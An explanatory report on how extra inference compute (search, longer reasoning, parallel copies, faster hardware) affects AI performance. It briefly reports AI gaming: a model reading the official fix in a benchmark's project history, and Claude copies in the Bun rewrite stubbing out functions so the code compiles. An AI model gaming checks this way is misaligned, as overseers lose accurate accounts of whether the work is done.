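Outside board games, the number of possibilities at each step may grow as one looks further ahead. Someone forecasting a house price ten years ahead has to consider a possible new railway line, which they could ignore when forecasting next year's price. Suppose a planner has to consider two possibilities per step when looking two steps ahead, and three per step when looking four steps ahead. The number of cases rises from 2² = 4 to 3⁴ = 81, instead of the 2⁴ = 16 there would be if the planner still had two possibilities per step. At that rate, looking eight steps ahead means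 five possibilities per step and 5⁸ cases, or about 390,000, compared with 2⁸ = 256. The number of steps the planner can look ahead then grows even more slowly than the logarithm of computation.

Feedback along the way can eliminate much of this search. An engineer designing a 20-step process with two options per step has about a million combinations to consider. If she can test the product after step 10, she has only 1,024 combinations to consider for each half. Learning also reduces search. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the moves its search selected, so the next search starts from better first guesses.

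### Search and playing strength

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them, and an average club player has a rating of around 1,500. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes an early experiment in which each extra turn a program searched ahead added about 200 points. If every extra turn multiplies the computation needed by the same factor, each doubling of computation should add a fixed number of points. In practice, the gain per doubling has fallen as programs have improved. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, the usual estimate was 50 points per doubling of speed in the mid-2000s and nearer 30 a decade later.

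Braun measured the decline within a single program by giving the same trained network different amounts of search in games against the chess engine Stockfish 13.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and could be off by about 50 points, so the difference between 57 and 41 may be chance. The drop from 141 is too large to be chance. Part of it might have occurred because the program explored several lines at once in its two largest searches, so it chose some lines before the latest results were available.

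More search doesn't make up for a weak evaluation if the opponent gets more search too. Braun trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and it was 176 points weaker when both used 25 searches per move. The gap grew to 258 points when both used 250 searches per move. The stronger network gained more from the same extra search, much as better designs gain more from extra training compute.

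In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured how training and search substitute for each other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

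Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. More compute may give a player a larger pool of strategies to pick from, but Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He later decided this was because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

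However, training happens once, while search happens on every move. Suppose training takes T units of computation and all the searches over the program's lifetime take S. Ten times the training adds 9T and cuts search by 14/15 of S, which saves computation overall if S is more than about 9.6 times T. By this reasoning, a heavily used system should get more training, while a system that answers a few very hard questions should use more computation on each one. The figure of 15 applies to Hex on a small board, where no program can do better than perfect play, and may be very different for language models.

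### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so it can't spend extra computation on a difficult one. But every token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result, check it, find a contradiction and try another approach in one chain of reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to do this, and many now offer an effort setting that makes the chain longer or shorter. Making several independent attempts also uses more computation, but each one starts from scratch.

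Harder problems need longer chains of reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) found that problems that took people ten times as long needed about 15 times as many reasoning tokens from a model. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in computation needed to look further ahead. The two are consistent because people also have to search, so a problem that takes a person ten times as long doesn't require looking ten times as far ahead.

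On exam-style questions, scores rise fairly smoothly with effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, shows this on eight benchmarks in maths, science, general knowledge and code. When the same model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always produced more tokens but was only weakly linked to higher accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns beyond a moderate effort setting in every model family it examined. The return also depends on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, more effort helped GPT-6 Astra greatly in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter, where low effort already left almost no room for improvement.

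*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks at higher effort but also failed some they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. The agents tried each task only once per setting, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The result therefore suggests that the extra effort had no measurable benefit, but it isn't evidence that the effort did harm.

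Extra effort raised Sol's average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 on the SWE-Bench Pro software tasks that it solved at every effort setting. Sol used more tokens per step and took about twice as many steps, rereading a growing record at each one. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost. On tasks that a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, always solved, it cost over four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4.

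At higher effort, a model can also score better by finding the answer instead of working it out. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with a project history that contained the official fix. Sol read that fix on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75 per cent at extra high effort. When Sun's team removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent. Plotting score against tokens on the original benchmark would therefore exaggerate how much reasoning helps.

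Some problems remain too hard for models even with the extra tokens. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles of increasing difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent on the easiest puzzles to 5.7 per cent on the hardest. Across all the models, average output rose from about 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. This pattern would arise if the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially with difficulty, because a few times as many tokens would then cover a shrinking share of them. Longer answers were less accurate overall, but mostly because the models wrote more on harder puzzles, so a simple comparison of long and short answers is misleading.

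### Returns over hours of work

Some tasks let an agent keep improving its solution for hours, for example by making a program run faster. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 71 such tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks fall into ten categories, including graphics-chip code, formal proofs, games and scientific modelling. The analysis covered ten model versions, with four or five in each category. The score at each checkpoint is the best verified result so far, so it never falls.

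Within a category, a model's average score fits this curve:

score / (1 − score) = starting odds × (computation / starting computation)^κ

The left-hand side is the odds of the score. Doubling the computation multiplies these odds by 2^κ, where κ depends on the model and the category. Zheng and colleagues measure computation by how long an agent has worked or what share of its budget it has used, not in FLOP.

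The average score across the ten categories rose from 38.3 to 44.9 while working time grew 2.5-fold on AutoLab and threefold on EdgeBench. If a single curve described these averages, κ would be between 0.25 and 0.3, and each doubling would multiply the odds by about 1.2. One doubling would raise a score of 50 to about 55, but a score of 90 only to 91.5. Going from 50 to 90 would take around 12 doublings, or 4,000 times the computation, which is far beyond the range of the data.

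Although average scores rose, the share of models still improving fell. On a typical task, 83 per cent of models improved between the first two checkpoints, but only 48 per cent did between the last two. The share fell in all ten categories, and it still fell when the researchers ignored gains of up to 0.1 points.

Part of this fall comes from how the intervals are spaced. The first interval on EdgeBench runs from 2 to 4 hours, which doubles the computation, while the last runs from 10 to 12 hours and adds only a fifth. AutoLab's intervals have the same problem. If each doubling of computation brings similar gains, fewer models should improve in the last interval. The figures therefore show that two more hours become less likely to help as a run gets longer, but they don't show whether the same is true of another doubling.

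A high early score doesn't guarantee large later gains. On AutoLab's system-optimisation tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 started at about 51 points each. Gemini made all its gains in the first 60 per cent of the budget and finished at 60.5. GLM kept improving and finished at 63.5.

To explain such differences, Zheng and colleagues condensed each model's results on 29 other benchmarks into five numbers. In each category, they weighted those numbers one way to predict the starting score and another way to predict growth, and different abilities mattered for each. For example, one of the five numbers contrasts skill at carrying out tasks as an agent with knowledge and reasoning. In formal proofs, a higher value of that number raised one prediction and lowered the other.

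The abilities behind a high final score also differed from those behind late improvement. In systems and software engineering, scores on two benchmarks that test work on whole code projects had a rank correlation of 0.90 with final scores, but only 0.30 with how often a model was still improving near the end. Scores on GPQA's science questions had a correlation of 1.00 with late improvement, but that category has only five models. An unrelated benchmark would put five models in the same order by chance once in 120 tries, and the researchers examined 290 combinations of benchmark and category. The individual correlations are therefore best treated as suggestions for further tests.

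The curve forecast later scores quite well. When fitted to roughly the first two-thirds of each run, with the benchmark data included, it missed later category averages by 2.31 points. Fitting a separate curve to each model without the benchmark data missed by 2.52 points, and assuming no further progress missed by 3.10. However, the researchers settled on five numbers partly by looking at the later errors. When they used only early data to choose how many numbers to keep, the error was 2.43 or 2.49, barely better than without the benchmarks. So for a model with some early results, the forecast's accuracy comes mostly from the shape of the curve.

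Zheng and colleagues also turned their forecasts into a stopping rule. After each interval, the rule checks whether the expected gain justifies continuing, given how the current run is going. Applied to past runs, it would have saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4 per cent of the final score on AutoLab and 3.3 per cent on EdgeBench.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make an answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. One task was to count the fruits when a user has an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probability statements added to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes reached the simple answer and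 then returned to the distracting numbers.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked models for more or less reasoning, which tests the effect of length fairly directly. Second, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On the counting task with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. This second comparison can exaggerate the harm, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result. R1's accuracy showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.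 On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

Work from 2026 suggests the problem persists in a milder form. *The Reasoning Tax* reports lower accuracy at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA's hardest questions and for GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning began to hurt at around 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones, so no single limit suits both. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that reasoning chains can become unstable and repetitive when they run too long. Other tests found no clear effect. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks agents to organise scattered information, higher effort changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score by −1.0 points (interval −3.0 to +0.7). The higher setting used only 12 per cent more tokens, so this was a weak test of much longer reasoning.

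*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The first seems far more common in the results of Sun and colleagues. Higher effort settings used much more computation on tasks that every setting solved, but right answers turned wrong no more often than chance would produce. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. In their tests, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, but it requires a reliable check.

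## Running many copies at once

A developer with plenty of computing power can run many copies of a model at once instead of letting one copy think for longer. A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it takes very little computation, but the available hardware limits how many copies can run. What they achieve together depends on the task and on how the developer combines their work.

### How many copies the hardware allows

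Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Generating one token takes about 2 × N, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter in use. If a cluster of chips switches from training a model to running it, the model's size therefore cancels out:

tokens per second = 6ND / (2N × training time) = 3D / training time

Suppose the cluster trained the model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It could ideally generate about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for 104,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier model could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Ten words are about 13 tokens, and at that speed the same cluster would support about 390,000 copies.

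Real figures are lower, partly because a model has to read before it writes, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models general use as 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output, and the longest agent requests as 128,000 for 1,000. For general use, the cluster processes nine tokens for each one it writes, which cuts the 104,000 copies to about 11,600. For the longest agent requests, it processes 129, which leaves about 800. Keeping the results of earlier reading in memory recovers much of this loss when an agent returns to the same text.

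Memory speed is another limit. To write the next token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's example. One fetch can serve many users, so total output rises as more users share it. But the chips must also fetch a separate record of each user's text so far. In Epoch's idealised calculation, adding users to a rack of 72 chips raises its total output up to about 870 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but only up to 130 when they are 25,000. Adding more users than that slows each user's output without raising the total.

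Epoch AI then fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated memory speed. With these corrections, all the Blackwell chips in its estimate (the Nvidia generation on sale at the end of 2025) could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with short inputs, but only 500 million with the longest. If each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, that is enough for roughly 400 million copies with short inputs, or 10 million with the longest.

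It is also hard to estimate how many human workers a group of copies can match. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated this number for OpenAI's hardware, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It estimated that the company produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output would match 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same output would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

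Forethought raises the same problem for future systems. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one second, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Independent attempts with a checker

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

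chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy has a 5 per cent chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one finds it is 40 per cent with 10 copies and 92 per cent with 50. The copies work at the same time, so this takes about as long as a single attempt. Researchers call the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts pass@k, and they also use it to test what training has added to a model.

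The formula holds for one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at a set of problems. If it has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem, 50 copies will solve about 92 per cent of them. If it has a 10 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 50 copies will solve about 50 per cent. If it always solves the same 5 per cent of problems and never the others, 50 copies will still solve only 5 per cent.

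Real tasks seem to be a mixture, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's two-hour tasks and always failed on others. But METR gave it only six attempts at each task, and a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all six about 74 per cent of the time. So 50 or 100 copies might solve some of the tasks that looked impossible.

All this assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, then

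share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 5 per cent and f at 1 per cent, 84 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If f rises to 5 per cent, only 51 per cent are. Running more copies doesn't raise this share, because accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to accepted right ones. Harder problems also need a stricter checker. When p is 0.5 per cent and the checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

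Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests can be checked strictly. A person usually has to judge a research plan or an essay, so making a thousand attempts at one mostly adds to what that person has to read.

### Voting

Without a checker, a developer can take the copies' most common answer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two answers and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority in a group of 11 is then right 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter has a 40 per cent chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

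When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the right one wins a vote among many copies if it is more common than any single wrong one. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time can do very well if its mistakes are all different. But if 40 per cent of its attempts make the same mistake, the vote converges on that mistake as copies are added. A perfect checker would still find the right answer among ten such attempts 97 per cent of the time.

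Shared errors weaken voting even when a model is usually right. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of the answers right in a long exam with two options per question. If each copy has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting any question right, a majority vote among 101 copies raises the score to about 98 per cent. If every copy gets the same 60 per cent of questions right, voting leaves the score unchanged. Copies of one model have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so the second case can be closer to the truth.

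Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of votes. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies is 0.2, 100 copies provide about as much information as 4.8 independent voters, and adding more copies can never raise that to 5. Agreement among copies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 95 out of 100 give the same answer, they may all be making the same error.

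### Dividing the work

Copies can also work on different parts of a job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain in speed. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest perfectly, then

gain in speed = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If 10 per cent of the work is serial, running more copies can't make the whole task more than 10× faster, because the serial part takes the same time however many copies run. A hundred copies give a 9.2× speedup, and adding 900 more raises it only to 9.9×.

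| Serial share | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The law applies to a job of fixed size. A larger job may have a smaller serial share, so a company with a million copies would get more from them by taking on bigger projects than by trying to finish a small one sooner.

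Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for human-equivalent processing power) applies Amdahl's law to intelligence. If intelligence is a strongly serial task, more processors won't help much. According to the post, they should help, because the brain is enormously parallel and so are many AI methods, including search. This argument is good for processors inside one mind but weaker for separate minds. Neurons exchange signals directly through a vast number of connections, whereas copies of a model usually have to put their conclusions into messages for one another. Within a single language model, chips share the arithmetic for each token in parallel, but the model normally writes its tokens in order.

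Amdahl's law leaves out the time copies spend writing and reading messages. If everyone in a team talks to everyone else, 10 copies form 45 pairs and 100 copies form 4,950. Even if coordination time grows only in proportion to the number of copies, it limits the useful size of a team. If 10 per cent of a job is serial and each copy adds coordination time equal to 0.1 per cent of the original working time, the fastest team has 30 copies and finishes about 6.3 times as fast as a single worker without that overhead. A team of 100 would be only 4.8 times as fast.

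### Single agents and teams in controlled tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of AI agents on six benchmarks to find out when teams help. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and a matched budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

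One arrangement used a single agent. In another, independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator handed out subtasks and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their members could also message each other directly.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
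|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team's score was 81 per cent higher than the single agent's. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one after another didn't study any of them in enough depth.

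On PlanCraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the ingredients and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used part of the budget.

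Using a team changed the score by an average of −0.3 per cent across all six benchmarks. This average is not very informative because it combines very large gains and losses. A formula fitted to the results picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of combinations that the researchers had held back, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting actual scores on an unfamiliar kind of task.

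Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. The term in their formula that links a high single-agent score to smaller gains from a team fell just short of significance after a correction for testing many terms. They also treat this link only as a tendency once they allow for having just six benchmarks. On Workbench, decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent, which scored 63 per cent.

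Another problem is that the researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so a single result on either benchmark could be off by about 20 percentage points. The differences of a few points on software repair could easily be due to chance, but the results for finance and PlanCraft are too large and consistent to be explained that way.

The experiment fixed the total budget, so members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. It therefore doesn't show how well a team would do if a company with spare chips gave each extra copy a full budget. The poor results for independent agents also aren't evidence against repeated sampling or voting, because nobody checked their answers or counted votes. Earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite found that five agents together did better than fewer on short coding problems that need no interaction, because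 voting can correct errors when later steps don't build on earlier ones.

As teams grew, the number of turns needed to coordinate them rose faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Based on a curve fitted to the averages, going from three agents to six multiplies the turns by about 2.9. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated.

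Mixing models, an obvious way to reduce shared errors, helped only a little at best in 13 mixed teams. Centralised teams of mixed strength scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

More recently, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in web development. Its title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. As the team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell to a minimum at about eight agents and then rose again. If agents could divide a fixed job perfectly, that number would halve each time the team doubled. These results concern token use, so they don't confirm or contradict the accuracy results of Kim and colleagues.

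### Sixty-four copies and one large program

A real project in May 2026 used far larger teams than these experiments did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's developers chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

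Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to the translation. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude divided up all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The copies soon interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one of them set aside unsaved changes in the shared project, another restored them and a third wiped them out. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own working version of the code. Later, when he told them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. The empty functions compiled but didn't do what the originals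 were meant to do, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the new code took about two days. None of it worked at first, and Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors once the code's structure was in order. Repairs and testing took most of the 11 days and were harder to speed up because the copies shared a machine and had to wait for slow tests.

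Token use also shows how far real copies fall short of the ideal calculation. The copies wrote 690 million tokens but read 78 billion, or 113 for each one written, and 92 per cent of that reading came from stored results. Over the 11 days, they wrote an average of about 730 tokens a second, or 11 each if all 64 had worked throughout. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second without a break would have needed 160 days to write as much, so by this rough measure the 64 copies were about 15 times as fast as one.

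The task suited a large team unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, most files could go to separate copies, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million individual checks. Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which have since been fixed. In one case, a line of code ran in the test version but not in the released one, because it was inside a check that Rust leaves out of releases.

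Nobody translated Bun with one copy or with eight, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the number of copies and how much from the speed and skill of each one. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is an informed guess. He also supervised the copies for most of the 11 days, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude. There is some outside confirmation that the new version of Bun is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

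### Many equal minds and one better idea

Forethought argues that by the time AI can fully automate AI research, the available copies will probably be equivalent to millions of top human researchers, if each copy matches one. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do any kind of AI software research, and most of them are not improving the most advanced systems. On this view, enough equally capable copies would together amount to a far more capable researcher, even if none were better than the best people today.

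The usual reply is that some problems need one better idea, which more minds of the same kind may never have. If each independent attempt has no chance of success, a million copies do no better than one. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, so many attempts can make up for a very low chance. But a better mind with a 5 per cent chance per attempt would do as well in 20 attempts, leaving only 20 answers to check instead of a million.

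A similar calculation applies when ideas vary in quality instead of either working or failing. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 better, and the best of a million about 4.9. A mind whose typical idea was one standard deviation better than the copies' would therefore need only about 10,000 ideas to match the best of their million. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, so a million of their ideas would include fewer distinct ones than this calculation assumes.

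In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The voters played much better than most of them could have alone, largely because they found the best thinking in the group and acted on it. A few strong young players helped by publishing analysis for everyone to use. A simple vote among equals doesn't identify the best thinking in this way.

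AI research seems to need both many researchers and rare ideas. In the reconstruction by Gundlach's team, two changes brought most of the gains in training efficiency, and thousands of small improvements contributed much less. This supports the view that progress depends on rare ideas. But if each researcher has some chance of finding the next important change, having more researchers makes it more likely that someone finds it soon.

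Recognising a design change like the Transformer may be harder than proposing one, because a test on small models would have understated the Transformer's advantage. Millions of copies could propose new designs far faster than anyone could test them at full size, and running the copies would take chips that the tests also need.

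## Faster hardware and the limits on finished work

Extra chips can run more copies of a model without making any one copy faster. Suppose a proof takes a million tokens of reasoning and every token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second, the proof takes about five and a half hours, and the only way to shorten that is to generate each token faster.

Faster processor clocks have done little to reduce latency. Intel sold a 3 GHz processor in 2002, and ten years later the fastest production processor ran at 5.5 GHz. Chips have improved since then mainly by doing more operations in parallel, which raises throughput much more easily than it reduces latency.

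### What limits the speed of one copy

To write a token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from memory, because its fast internal store is far too small to hold them all. For a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so it sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of parameters in use

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips on several large open models. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, which take up about 50 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's B200 chip can read about 8 terabytes a second, so reading these parameters limits it to 8 TB/s ÷ 50 GB = 160 tokens a second, or 6.25 milliseconds per token. The same chip would take roughly 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, which is about 100 billion operations.

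Real speeds are lower because chips don't reach their full stated memory speed. At 30 per cent of that speed, for example, 160 tokens a second would become 48. Reading the stored record of the user's text also takes time. Sharing the chips with other users slows each token further in a model like V4 Pro, because different tokens use different parameters, so the chips have to read more of the 1.6 trillion parameters when they process more tokens together.

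Storing each parameter in half a byte would raise the limit to 320 tokens a second but could reduce accuracy. To go much faster, a developer has to split the parameters across more chips, generate more than one token each time the parameters are read, or use faster memory.

### Getting past the memory limit

Eight chips that each hold an eighth of every layer can read the parameters eight times as fast as one chip, but they have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer needs two exchanges between chips, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. The exchanges then add 1.2 milliseconds to every token. Eight chips would produce about 500 tokens a second, compared with 1,280 without the exchanges, and 64 chips would produce about 770. Adding more chips could never raise the rate above 833, and in practice exchanges among more chips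 take longer.

Engineers can also put different layers on different chips. This lets them run models that don't fit on a single B200 server, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But each token still has to pass through the layers in order, so splitting the layers up increases throughput without making one chain of thought much faster.

Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading of the parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects and then adds one token of its own. With the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each guess has an independent chance a of acceptance and the small model makes g guesses, then

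average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80 per cent chance of acceptance for each, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. More guesses at the same acceptance rate cannot raise that above 5. At a 60 per cent acceptance rate, four guesses give about 2.3 tokens. The actual speedup is smaller because producing the guesses takes time. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported speedups of two to three times in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023).

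Speculative decoding works best on predictable text, so it may help least when a model has to find an unusual idea. It also uses arithmetic capacity that a busy chip could use to serve other users. Software can also limit its use. Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 ran very poorly on B200 chips because a widely used serving program could not, until recently, combine speculative decoding with placing a model's layers on separate chips.

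Specialised chips replace ordinary memory with much faster memory on the processor. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor about the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of such memory and a stated bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. Dividing that bandwidth by 50 gigabytes gives 420,000 tokens a second. No service comes near that speed, because the time needed for each layer's arithmetic and for signals between chips sets a much lower limit. On-chip memory also takes up a lot of silicon. Holding V4 Pro at one byte per parameter would take 37 of these processors, not counting memory for users' text.

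### What speed costs

Cerebras announced in November 2024 that it could run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second, for $6 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second, but it was smaller than the ordinary GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that was up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Quilici and colleagues compared the cost of running GLM 5.3, another large open model, on general-purpose chips at 150 tokens a second per user.

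High speed is expensive partly because fewer users can share each reading of the parameters. It also helps less than the headline figure suggests, because users have to wait for the model to read their input. The effective speed is

output tokens / (wait for first token + output tokens × time per token)

In the V4 Pro tests, which replayed real coding sessions, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. At 50 tokens a second, with a two-second wait for the first token, this request takes 10.3 seconds. Generating tokens ten times as fast, with the same wait, cuts the total to 2.8 seconds, a 3.6-fold speedup. A two-second wait is realistic. According to Quilici and colleagues, typical production systems for agents start about nine in ten requests within a limit that varies by system from 0.2 to 5 seconds.

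### How fast capacity is growing

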